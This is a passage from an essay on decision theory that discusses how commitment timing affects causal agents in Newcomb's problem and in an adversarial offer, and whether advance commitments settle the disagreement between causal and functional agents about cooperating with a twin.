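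The timing of commitments creates a further difficulty. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal agent that follows whatever policy it would have committed to just before its first decision. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. It one-boxes, because a commitment on Thursday would have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would two-box. The agent also still buys a box in the adversarial offer, where the prediction comes before its only decision.

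Letting agents make commitments doesn't remove the disagreement about logical dependence either. MacAskill's reasons for being cooperative, such as gaining a good reputation, are causal, and they don't apply to twins who meet once and can't observe each other. If each twin could bind herself in advance, in a separate room, a causal agent would commit to defecting and a functional agent would commit to cooperating.
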